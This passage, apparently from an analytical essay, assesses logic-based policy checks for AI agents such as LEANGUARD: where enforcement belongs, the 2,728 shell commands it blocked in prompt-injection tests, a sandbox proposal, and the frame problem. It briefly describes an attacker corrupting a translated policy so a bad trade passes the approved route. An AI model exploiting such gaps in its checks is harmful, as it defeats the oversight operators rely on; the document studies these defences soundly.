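But the operating system is a poor place to decide whether a refund is fair, because at that level a refund is just data sent over a network connection, and the order, customer and payment method are hard to identify. Similarly, LEANGUARD could not determine the effects of general shell commands, which can make a computer do almost anything, so it stopped 2,728 of them in the prompt-injection tests. A hospital or shop would do better to let the operating system enforce the route and have the check apply the rules to specific tools, such as "issue refund" or "give dose", whose effects people have described in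 advance.

Rashie recommends isolating the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no default access to files or networks, which would help to prevent bypassing. But if an attacker corrupted the translated policy so that it allowed a bad trade, the software would send that trade to the market through the approved route. Rashie's claim that the sandbox would contain the damage from a corrupted policy therefore does not follow.

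### How far this answers the critics of logic

McDermott and Birnbaum criticised attempts to build intelligence out of deduction, and these designs do not try to do that. LEANGUARD's 583 lines of customer-service rules, for example, did not require anyone to formalise common sense.

The frame problem, which is the problem of stating what each action leaves unchanged, also becomes much smaller. LEANGUARD takes a fresh copy of the relevant records before each decision, so it need not derive that an order delivered yesterday is still delivered. This works because what a shop has sold and refunded can be largely established from its database, whereas whether the patient in bed 4 is still in pain cannot be established from any database. Exceptions that nobody thought to list remain a problem in both settings.

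The answer to the objection about speed is more complete, but it covers only a simpler kind of rule. LEANGUARD's conditions concern recorded facts and past events, so a program can evaluate them one after another without searching for a proof. Its policies don't use stit logic or logics of violated duties, whose proofs can take much longer to find. Two robots sharing an intensive care unit would need such logics, and we can't infer how long those proofs would take from the speed of Amazon's access checks or the 2 milliseconds of LEANGUARD's repair search.
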